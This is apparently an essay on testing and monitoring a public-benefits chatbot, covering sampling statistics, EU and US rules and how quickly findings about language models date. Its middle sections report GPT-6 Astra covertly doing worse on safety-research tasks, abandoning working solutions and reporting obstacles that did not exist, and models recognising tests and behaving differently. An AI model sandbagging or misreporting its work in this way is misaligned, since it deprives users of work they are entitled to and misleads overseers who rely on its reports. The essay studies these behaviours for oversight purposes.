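The questions may change too, partly in response to the chatbot. If it answers savings questions well, claimants may trust it with harder ones. Staff may also use such a tool less over time, as *Helping the Helpers* reports from a 14-week trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. The questions they still ask may not be typical of the earlier ones.

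Tests before launch cannot anticipate every failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures during internal use of a new model that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

To detect changes in the model, the office can keep 1,000 private questions with agreed answers and rerun them whenever the supplier announces a new version. It should also run some of them every week, in case the supplier changes the model without announcing it.

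Staff should compare the results question by question. Suppose that, on a 1,000-question test, the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 2 right that the old one got wrong. The score falls by only one percentage point. But if the two versions were equally good, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 12 or more losses would be less than 1%. The same fall made up of 25 losses and 15 gains is much weaker evidence that the new version is worse, because at least 25 losses in 40 changes would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

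The test set has to be updated when the rules change. If the savings limit changes but the answer key does not, a model that still gives the old limit is marked correct.

### Checking live answers

A fixed set of test questions cannot show that claimants have started asking about something else, so staff need to check a random sample of real answers. Complaints are not enough, because many claimants cannot recognise a bad answer.

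Suppose staff check 300 answers a month, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The office tolerates an error rate of 1%, so a model exactly at the limit would produce three wrong answers in the sample on average, and sometimes more by chance. If the office raises an alarm at a or more wrong answers, the false-alarm rate is

P(X ≥ a) = 1 − Σ C(300, x) · 0.01ˣ · 0.99³⁰⁰⁻ˣ, summed over x from 0 to a − 1

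where X is the number of wrong answers in the sample. Replacing 0.01 and 0.99 with other error rates gives the chance of detecting a real problem.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm at 7 wrong answers | Chance of an alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 39% | 25% |
| 3% | 80% | 68% |
| 5% | 99% | 98% |

With an alarm level of 7, a model whose error rate is at the 1% limit has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 13% for a level of 8. But if the error rate doubles to 2%, the office would wait two and a half months on average for an alarm at 7 and almost four at 8. Each month of delay means 100 extra wrong answers, while a false alarm takes staff perhaps a day to investigate, so 7 is the better choice.

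This sample is nearly useless for checking the office's stricter limit, that at most 0.1% of answers wrongly tell someone they do not qualify, because a model at that limit would make only 0.3 such errors per 300 answers on average. A separate sample drawn only from the answers that tell someone they do not qualify would contain more of these errors. If there are 500 such answers a month, a sample of 300 of them would contain six errors on average for a model at the limit.

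The calculation is also correct only if staff recognise every wrong answer. If they catch only 70%, a true error rate of 3% looks like 2.1%, and the chance of an alarm at 7 falls from 80% to about 44%. Given what happened to the caseworkers in Los Angeles, staff should work out each answer from the rules before they look at the chatbot's.

A language model could grade many more answers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared a model's ratings of chats with people's ratings on random samples of 500. The two agreed more than 85% of the time on every measure, although the model missed things that experienced staff inferred from context. That is not accurate enough to enforce a 1% limit on errors, because a grader that misjudged one answer in ten would mark about 11% of answers as wrong when only 1% were. Staff could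 still use the model's results to find topics where the number of suspected errors had suddenly risen.

After an alarm, staff can use the fixed set to look for the cause. If the model now does worse on it, the model, its instructions or its tools have probably changed. If results on the fixed set and within each topic are steady, claimants are probably asking more of the difficult questions. If the errors are concentrated on one topic, the cause is probably a new rule, and staff can take over that topic while they investigate.

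The office knows about some changes in advance, such as the April change in the savings limit. Staff should test the affected questions on the day the new limit takes effect, because if the chatbot missed the change, it could give 800 wrong answers before the first monthly check was complete.

### When the same work gets less effort

Monitoring is also necessary because a model may behave differently in use than in tests. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they looked like AI safety research, and that the model did not disclose this to the user.

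*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers prepared pairs of tasks with the same technical content. They changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They then graded the work against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

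OpenAI investigated because its own staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist, according to the company's report as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The company's monitors had not flagged this behavior as misconduct.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after the researchers also removed cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This suggests the doubts mattered, but it does not prove they caused the poor work, since the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways.

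OpenAI's simplest explanation for the gap is excessive caution. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, and the company found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, although it could not rule out motives absent from the written reasoning. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi describes a model uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to evade safeguards. The researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would just say it did not want to help. Nanda's point matters more to anyone relying on a model, because people can work around a refusal but may mistake poor work for proof that a task is impossible.

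Nobody has shown that Astra treats benefit questions this way, but the office can use the same method to check. Staff can write pairs of questions that depend on the same rule but differ in how suspicious they sound. One claimant might ask how to report a new job, and another how to report a job they failed to mention last year. If the second answer leaves out steps that apply to both, staff have found a fault that counting refusals would miss.

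### When a model recognises a test

The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is harder to measure if the model can tell the two apart. According to Transformer, Astra's written reasoning mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's that it might be under evaluation. Astra may recognise tests even more often than this suggests, because it writes down less of its reasoning. The outside evaluator Apollo Research considered its results less informative for this reason. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests.

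Recognition does not prove that a model behaves better when tested. But it removes the reason for assuming that it behaves the same. If a model recognises a share r of the test cases, then

measured failure rate = r · (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) · (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 1.4%, less than a third of the rate in real use. Testers who knew the model recognised 80% of the cases could work out that the rate in use was at most 1.4%/0.2 = 7%, provided that the model treats unrecognised tests like real work. If it recognised 99% of them, the same calculation would give no useful upper limit.

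Adding more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. If the office's model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 80% of them as tests, only the other 600 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Testers cannot directly measure r, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

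Astra's record is a reason for caution about test results. At its launch, OpenAI's safety overview described Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Two months later, OpenAI reported the hidden drop in effort. The two findings concern different behaviour, but the good overall result before launch had not ruled out a serious problem.

The office can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using claimants' past questions, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and sending them through the website claimants use, with the model's usual instructions. The monthly sample of live answers is even better evidence, as long as staff choose which answers to check only after the chatbot has sent them.

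## Checking whether a legal requirement for reliability can be tested

The office may also have to prove to a regulator that its AI is reliable. Whether it can depends on what the law requires it to show, which test would show it, how much error the law permits, and who has the access needed to run the test.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

This comparison assumes that the office is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A tool that sorts claims into eligible and ineligible is probably high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The office's chatbot is probably not high-risk, because it explains rules and leaves decisions to staff.

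*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. *Article 13* requires the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible. The European Commission publishes the current text of each article online.

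None of these articles sets a figure, and Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A single figure for every high-risk system would make little sense, because a 5% error rate could be harmless in one and disastrous in another. But without a figure, an inspector can check the paperwork more easily than the performance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the error rates, from matters of judgement, such as whether the accuracy is good enough for the intended use. A tool could therefore pass every yes-or-no check and still make too many mistakes for its intended use.

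### New dates and unfinished standards

For uses listed in the Act, such as evaluating eligibility for benefits, these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU adopted in July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

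If the office launched its sorting tool in November 2027 and kept the same design, it could wait until August 2030 to comply. If it launched the tool in January 2028, it would have to comply from the first day.

The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers, so these standards will strongly influence what providers test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has requested standards on accuracy, robustness and dataset quality, among other subjects.

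In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including setting up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a 2026 standard on quality management as published and the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development. None of the major published standards it lists sets out how to measure accuracy or robustness. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

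### Measuring whether data is representative

The office can turn "sufficiently representative" into a measurement for its test data if it records what kind of case each one is. Let q be the share of a kind of case in the test and p its share in use. If the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same, then

change in overall accuracy ≤ ½ · Σ|p − q| · (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)

where the sum covers all the kinds, and the accuracies are those of the kinds on which the model does best and worst. In the office's earlier example, complicated questions grew from 10% to 40% of the total, and the model was 50 points less accurate on them than on simple ones. The formula gives 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, exactly the fall in that example. If the office wants this source of error to be no more than one point, complicated questions must make up between 8% and 12% of those in use.

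This works only for differences the office has thought to record, and it would miss the April change in the savings limit. It also does not show whether the training data is adequate, because nobody has a comparable formula for predicting a language model's accuracy from the mix of its training texts. The office cannot inspect a commercial model's pre-training data, and it is unclear how far Article 10 applies to that data when the office does no training itself.

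Under the Act's Recital 122 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), authorities should presume that a system meets the corresponding data requirement if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflects the intended setting. This presumption covers only the data, so the provider still has to show that the system is accurate.

### The American approach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other qualities of trustworthy AI. Validation means providing objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

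An organisation has to specify the requirement, the time and the conditions itself. The office's written statement specifies most of these for the chatbot by limiting wrong answers to 1%, naming the model version and restricting questions to typed English. NIST's draft evaluation framework of August 2026 would help the office design the tests, but NIST does not set the error limit.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to a testable rule, because its reviewers consider a particular use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it proposed a way to judge AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. The company then assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible for that use,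 carries out the plan and reports the results.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which patients in a drug trial have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because the decision depends only on the model and a mistake could kill someone. If the evidence for the model is too weak, the company can collect more or reduce the model's influence by basing the decision on other evidence as well. The benefits office could reduce its tool's influence by having staff check every claim the tool marks as ineligible.

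For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, their risks and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The office could adopt a similar rule for new versions of its chatbot, such as requiring 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than one percentage point. Suppose the old and new versions are equally accurate overall, but on 4% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. The office would then need about 2,500 questions for the new version to have an 80% chance of passing. With 1,100 questions, the new version would pass only about half the time.

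The White House has taken a lighter approach with the largest developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord that includes internal controls, an internal safety team and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing". On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

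These controls are meant to stop models from doing things like entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The announcement does not mention how often a model gives wrong answers, so an audit under the accord might not help a benefits office choose a chatbot. An executive order of June 2026, described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, might not help either. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, and the government's tests concern the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

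### The rules compared

| Rule | What to show | Which test | Permitted error | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | The data represents the intended setting well enough | None specified | No figure | The provider for its own data, the model's developer for pre-training data |
| EU, Article 13 | The accuracy that users can expect | One the provider chooses and reports | No required margin | The provider, and users with marked cases of their own |
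| EU, Article 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy and robustness | Standards still under development | No figure | The provider, with help from the model's supplier |
| NIST framework | The system meets its requirements in a specific use | One the organisation chooses | The organisation decides | The organisation, as far as its suppliers allow |
| FDA credibility assessment | The model is credible for a stated context of use | One in the company's plan | Depends on the risk | The company, which reports to the FDA |
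| FDA change plan | The changed device still meets its criteria | One in the approved plan | Limits in the approved plan | The manufacturer |
| White House accord | The developer's safety controls work | Not yet published | No figure | The developer and the auditor it hires |

The FDA's change plans are the easiest of these to test, because the manufacturer and the agency agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. This approach requires an agency with enough expert reviewers to examine each product separately.

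### Testing the tool that sorts claims

Suppose the office builds its sorting tool on a supplier's language model and launches it under its own name in March 2028, which makes the office the provider. Staff test the tool on 1,000 past claims, of which 800 were eligible and 200 were not. It correctly sorts 760 of the eligible claims and 140 of the ineligible ones, so the office declares an accuracy of 90%.

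*Article 13* refers to the accuracy that "can be expected", and the tool's 90% accuracy can be expected only while four in five claims are eligible. The office should instead declare that the tool recognises 95% of eligible claims and 70% of ineligible ones, because those figures do not depend on the share of claims that are eligible.

The office must also decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. Managers might decide that the tool should mark no more than 5% of eligible claims as ineligible. The tool wrongly marked 40 of the 800 eligible claims, or 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 6.5%, at 95% confidence. The test would show with that confidence that the true rate is at most 5% only if the tool made no more than 29 such mistakes.

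A tool with a true error rate of 6% would have about a one in eight chance of making 40 mistakes or fewer, but almost no chance of making 29 or fewer. Article 15 doesn't specify which pass mark to use. The office should choose the stricter one before the test, since the looser one would often pass a tool that exceeds its own limit.

The office cannot test whether the tool is "as resilient as possible", because no test can rule out a better design. It can measure how much accuracy falls when staff reword claims or leave out a document, and compare the result with the results for other tools. To check consistency over time, it can review a random sample of sorted claims every month.

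The office also needs help from the supplier. The 2026 amendments require the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. If the office turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the company that first sold the system must also disclose the system's known limitations and give access for testing. These disclosure and access duties do not apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not use its system this way, so the office should read the terms before it builds anything.

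A regulator would need access too. The amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to some AI systems, mainly those built by the same company or group as the underlying model. The benefits office built its tool on another company's model, so a national authority would normally oversee the tool. That authority could read the office's technical documentation, but it would need the same claims and the same version of the model to repeat the test.

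### What experts could check in 2023

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked whether well-qualified experts could verify that an AI system meets official requirements. They examined two checklists for public bodies: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a purchasing guide from the World Economic Forum. They concluded that experts had only some of the tools they needed.

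| Subject | What experts could check | What needed new methods | What needed a wider judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelling quality, outliers and the balance between known groups | How flaws in the data affect results, and where else the data is safe to use | Which groups and labels matter |
| Performance in use | Whether a chosen measure crosses a limit | Which changes in the inputs matter, and in which uses a system can be certified | How much change is acceptable |
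| Individual decisions | Which small change in a simple case would change the result | Which training examples led a large model to its answer | What counts as a meaningful explanation |
| Human oversight | Which inputs the model is uncertain about | How to stop people relying on it too much | Which people to involve, and when |

The Canadian directive requires data to be relevant, accurate and up to date. In an afternoon, the office could check that the rules it gives its chatbot are up to date by comparing them with the law, but it could not do this for the billions of web pages in the model's training data. Shen and colleagues ask whether experts could ever check such data through the model alone, or whether the developer would have to disclose something about the data.

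They also list good practices that need no new science. Developers should test a system on several independent datasets, include enough hard cases, and report separate results for easy and hard cases, and for cases like and unlike the training data. A rule that required this would be much easier to enforce than one that requires "appropriate" accuracy, although someone would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

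The paper called existing methods of flagging uncertain inputs for people to inspect "reasonable", which was too optimistic, at least for language models. Later tests showed that these methods catch some wrong answers but miss those a model gives consistently, such as an outdated savings limit.

### Open problems in assessment and access

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that researchers would have to solve to support many proposed rules. One is knowing when a model has had enough testing. With the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. If a model never shows a harmful behavior in a test, it may be incapable of that behavior, or the testers may not have found the input that triggers it.

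This matters less for the office's average error rate, which it can estimate from a random sample, than for rare and serious failures, which a sample is likely to miss. The problem has become harder since 2024 because newer models more often show signs of recognising tests and may behave differently in them.

A test may also fail to measure what it is supposed to. Reuel and colleagues suggest building small models with a known flaw and checking whether the test detects it. The office could similarly give a copy of its chatbot last year's savings limit in secret, and reject the test if the copy passes.

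They also point out that benchmark scores may not predict how well a system works with real users. The trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles is progress on this problem, but it covered only one kind of benefit, and a regulator could not demand a similar trial for every product.

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues described a training-data search tool limited to a collection of 1.6 terabytes. A year later, another team made 46 terabytes searchable. Researchers have also begun to trace the answers of larger models to particular documents, though not reliably. Both methods require access to the training data, so they would not help an inspector who can only send questions to a commercial model.

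Outside testers can find more if they can examine a model's weights and training data, but developers worry about theft, misuse and the privacy of people in the data. Reuel and colleagues call for research into how much access each kind of audit needs, and into hardware or encryption that would let auditors run tests without seeing the weights. The new European duties and the American accord may give some testers more access, but they do not settle how much access testers need.

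Testers also need to keep their questions out of the training data. The survey describes a proposal to publish a test with its answers scrambled, so that anyone can check an answer but nobody can read the answers directly. This works best when the answers are hard to guess. An inspector testing the office's chatbot on yes-or-no questions would do better to keep the whole test private.

Outside researchers also lack records of how people use AI systems, partly because the records contain private information. The office has its claimants' questions, so it could draw a random sample, remove identifying details, and let an inspector mark the answers.

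Reuel and colleagues also warn that companies often replace a model without notice, after which nobody can repeat a test on the old one. None of the rules compared above clearly requires a supplier to keep an old version available. The office could require this in its contract, for at least as long as claimants can appeal a decision.

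## Whether policy should follow the current state of technical understanding

Suppose that in 2023 a benefits ministry told its offices to look up every reference in a chatbot's answer before sending it, because researchers had just found that ChatGPT invented 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews. If 2,000 answers a month contain one reference each and a lookup takes two minutes, staff spend 67 hours a month and catch 1,100 invented references. With a newer model that invents 0.5% of its references, they spend the same 67 hours and catch 10. In that time they could have checked 800 complete answers and would probably have found more mistakes, because a model with web search more often cites a real source that does not support its answer than invents one.

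The argument for tying policy to current technical evidence generalises from cases like this:

1. Rules about AI rest on beliefs about what models do, such as how often they invent references.
2. These beliefs go out of date as developers release new models.
3. Rules that rest on outdated or untested beliefs direct effort to the wrong problems.
4. Policymakers should therefore base rules on current evidence and revise them when it changes.

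Outdated beliefs can also make people too relaxed. An office that trusted last year's good test result might check too few of this year's answers. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list: that better evidence will arrive in time and that changing a rule will do less harm than keeping a bad one. Most critics of the argument attack that assumption.

### The case for evidence-based policy

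In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach had to be based on evidence and science. The same month, he asked three scholars to lead a working group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

The report neither supports nor opposes any particular bill. Medicine often relies on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of testing AI too immature for such a narrow standard of evidence. They also accept evidence from harms that have already occurred, simulations, the history of other technologies, and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model fail.

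They also want policy to produce more evidence. Developers would publish information about their training data, their safety practices, their tests before release and the effects of their models afterwards. Whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models would get legal protection. A reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur in use, which could show existing regulators where their powers fall short. Rishi Bommasani and other co-authors similarly argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should draw on evidence and help to produce it.

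Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, combining it, and reaching agreement among experts. If fifty benefits offices each measured their chatbot's error rate, someone would still have to make the figures comparable, and experts would have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer. Bommasani finds that many organisations produce evidence about AI and a few combine it, but there is no established process for reaching agreement. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise one.

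### How long findings about language models last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly beliefs about language models go out of date. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the test behind each one on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then calculated a relative effect size:

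e = effect on the trend line in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and an e of 0 means it has disappeared. A finding has expired if e is 0.2 or less. The finding that ChatGPT invented 55% of its references would expire once the trend line fell to 11%.

| Verdict | Number of findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references, abandoning a right answer when challenged |
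| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing to reverse a learned fact, making mistakes when instructions are spread over several messages, inventing the names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Preferring the model's own writing when judging texts, praising whatever the user prefers, producing uneven "random" numbers |

Findings that have since expired held for an average of about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems about six weeks after researchers described this behaviour, but their disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

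Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, while most of those that lasted concerned preferences. This may be because developers can easily check whether a model has counted letters correctly and train it until it does, but have no correct answer to check a preference against. Given the strengthened findings, if the benefits office used a model to grade its chatbot's answers, it should choose a different model from the one that wrote them, since a model might favour its own writing.

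### What the retest leaves open

An expired finding can still describe a serious problem. A chatbot that invented 11% of its references would be far outside the office's limit of 1% wrong answers. "Expired" also describes the trend across many models, and Queen and Zou note that the effect can stay strong in some of them. If an effect had vanished from nine models but remained at full strength in a tenth, the average would be only 0.1 of full strength, but an office that used the tenth model would still face the full effect.

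Many people also use older models. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, says that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people write with language models, including old ones. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that among software teams that reach models through the company Vercel, a typical model's use halves in about six weeks. Yet 20% of the teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5, almost as many as the 22% that used Haiku 5.5. A public office with a two-year contract might change models even more slowly.

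Because the retest used the original prompts, some of the improvement could come from contamination. Developers may have trained their models on famous examples, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", without fixing the same weakness elsewhere. Well-known failures may also be more likely to be fixed, so the 44% may not apply to less well-known findings. Even with a random sample of 50 findings, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

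Other studies show slower improvement. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that models perform worse when a user spreads a task over several messages instead of putting it all in one, though the loss shrank from 39% with earlier models to 33% with newer ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that newer models were only marginally better at choosing which papers belonged in a research review, although most of them ran at a setting that limits reasoning.

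Beliefs about models therefore often go out of date, but their age alone doesn't show which ones have. The ministry could not have dropped its rule on references just because the research was two years old. It would have had to repeat the test on the models that benefits offices were using.

### Knowledge that does not depend on the model

The limits on what a test can prove stay the same when a new model is released. For example, the rule of three, which the office uses when a test finds no failures, applies equally to models from 2023 and 2026.

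*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that four OpenAI models gave unstable results on data science tasks when tested between March and June 2025. The paper does not claim that newer models are equally unstable, so this finding may date quickly. Its main conclusion, that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging a model, is more lasting because it does not depend on which model was tested.

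Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that performance comparisons are valid for only a few months, while qualitative insights, including those about what the technology can and cannot do, last much longer. The shelf-life study gives reason to doubt this for insights about abilities, since the finding that models abandon right answers when challenged no longer holds. It seems more useful to ask what would have to change for a claim to become false.

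| Type of knowledge | Example | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| One model's error rate | The chatbot gets 2% of savings questions wrong | A new version, new instructions or a new savings limit |
| A failure common to many models | Models invent references | Better training or search tools |
| How people use AI | Caseworkers reject many correct suggestions | Experience with better tools |
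| What a test can prove | No failures in 300 tests supports a failure rate below 1% | Nothing, provided that the test meets the assumptions |

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly predicts that findings about trust and adoption will outlast rankings of models. The study of caseworkers in Los Angeles has a further advantage. The researchers set how many of the chatbot's suggestions were right, so the results can help predict how caseworkers would respond to any chatbot with similar accuracy.

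A test predicts a model's failure rate in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. This became harder to assume in 2026, as newer models showed more signs of recognising tests. A regulator could safely write the statistical method into law, because the mathematics remains true, but someone would have to keep checking whether its assumptions still held.

Researchers can make outdated claims easier to spot by naming the model and the date. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that concluded doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Faster publication would help only partly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* mentions a paper that appeared three days after its acceptance, when the newest model tested was already about 287 days old.

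### Who controls the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that policymakers need evidence, but object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments do nothing, especially when companies that benefit from inaction control much of the evidence. They compare recent calls for more proof with earlier debates about tobacco and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

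They give several reasons to think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the calculation the office uses for its tests, nine successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 28%.

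Money may also influence the debate. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Bommasani, the first author, was not one of the five. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. A policymaker would want to know about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

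Outsiders also have trouble producing their own evidence. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that current closed models are generally unsuitable for drawing scientific conclusions, because companies restrict information about how they build and run them. Models also become unavailable. Of the fifteen named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten could no longer be queried by 17 August 2026.

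In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI research can have "a very short shelf life", which could make this imbalance worse. A company can respond to any unfavourable study by saying that its latest model has fixed the problem. Outsiders may need months to check, and by then there may be another model. If regulators accepted only evidence about the newest model, they might never have enough to act on. They could avoid this by treating a documented failure as current until the company shows, with a test that others can repeat, that the failure no longer occurs.

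### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules that would produce information.

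They list 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems, have outsiders assess the risks, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a legal duty, a company has a reason not to write its concerns down, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

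By the researchers' count, the EU had at least partly met 14 of the 15 goals in February 2025, while the UK and the United States had each met one, by setting up an institute. No government on their list had met the goal of letting courts compare documents. These counts are out of date because they predate the EU's 2026 amendments and the American accord.

One objection is that the duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding of them. This is a good answer for those companies but would not justify placing the same duties on a benefits office. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. The researchers accept that it could, but say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

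The two sides now disagree less than their earlier exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and they do not insist on waiting for observed harm. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers may do. A duty to publish error rates does not settle that question, and it does not by itself prevent errors, since an office could publish the same bad result every month.

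### When harm may come before the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and published in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that are ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a risk that grows suddenly may cause harm before they act.

The benefits office could face a small version of this dilemma. Suppose a charity reports, from a handful of cases, that the chatbot's new version wrongly tells carers they do not qualify. Carers send 500 questions a month, and managers judge that this mistake does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the charity is right and half the answers are wrong, the chatbot's answers to carers are worth 250 − 19 × 250 = −4,500 points a month. If the charity is mistaken and 99% of the answers are right, they are worth 495 − 19 × 5 = 400.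 Passing the questions to staff scores 0. If p is the probability that the charity is right, the office should pass them on when

4,500p > 400(1 − p), which means p > 8.2%

The office should therefore switch the chatbot off even if the charity is probably mistaken. It should also check 100 of the answers, which would take about eight hours. About 50 will be wrong if the charity is right and about one if it is mistaken, so the office will soon know whether to switch the chatbot back on.

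Governments seldom get answers quickly, and some harms are irreversible. Casper and colleagues argue that governments sometimes have to act before they have proof. Their example is early research on the ozone hole, which predicted damage before anyone had detected it and led people to look for it.

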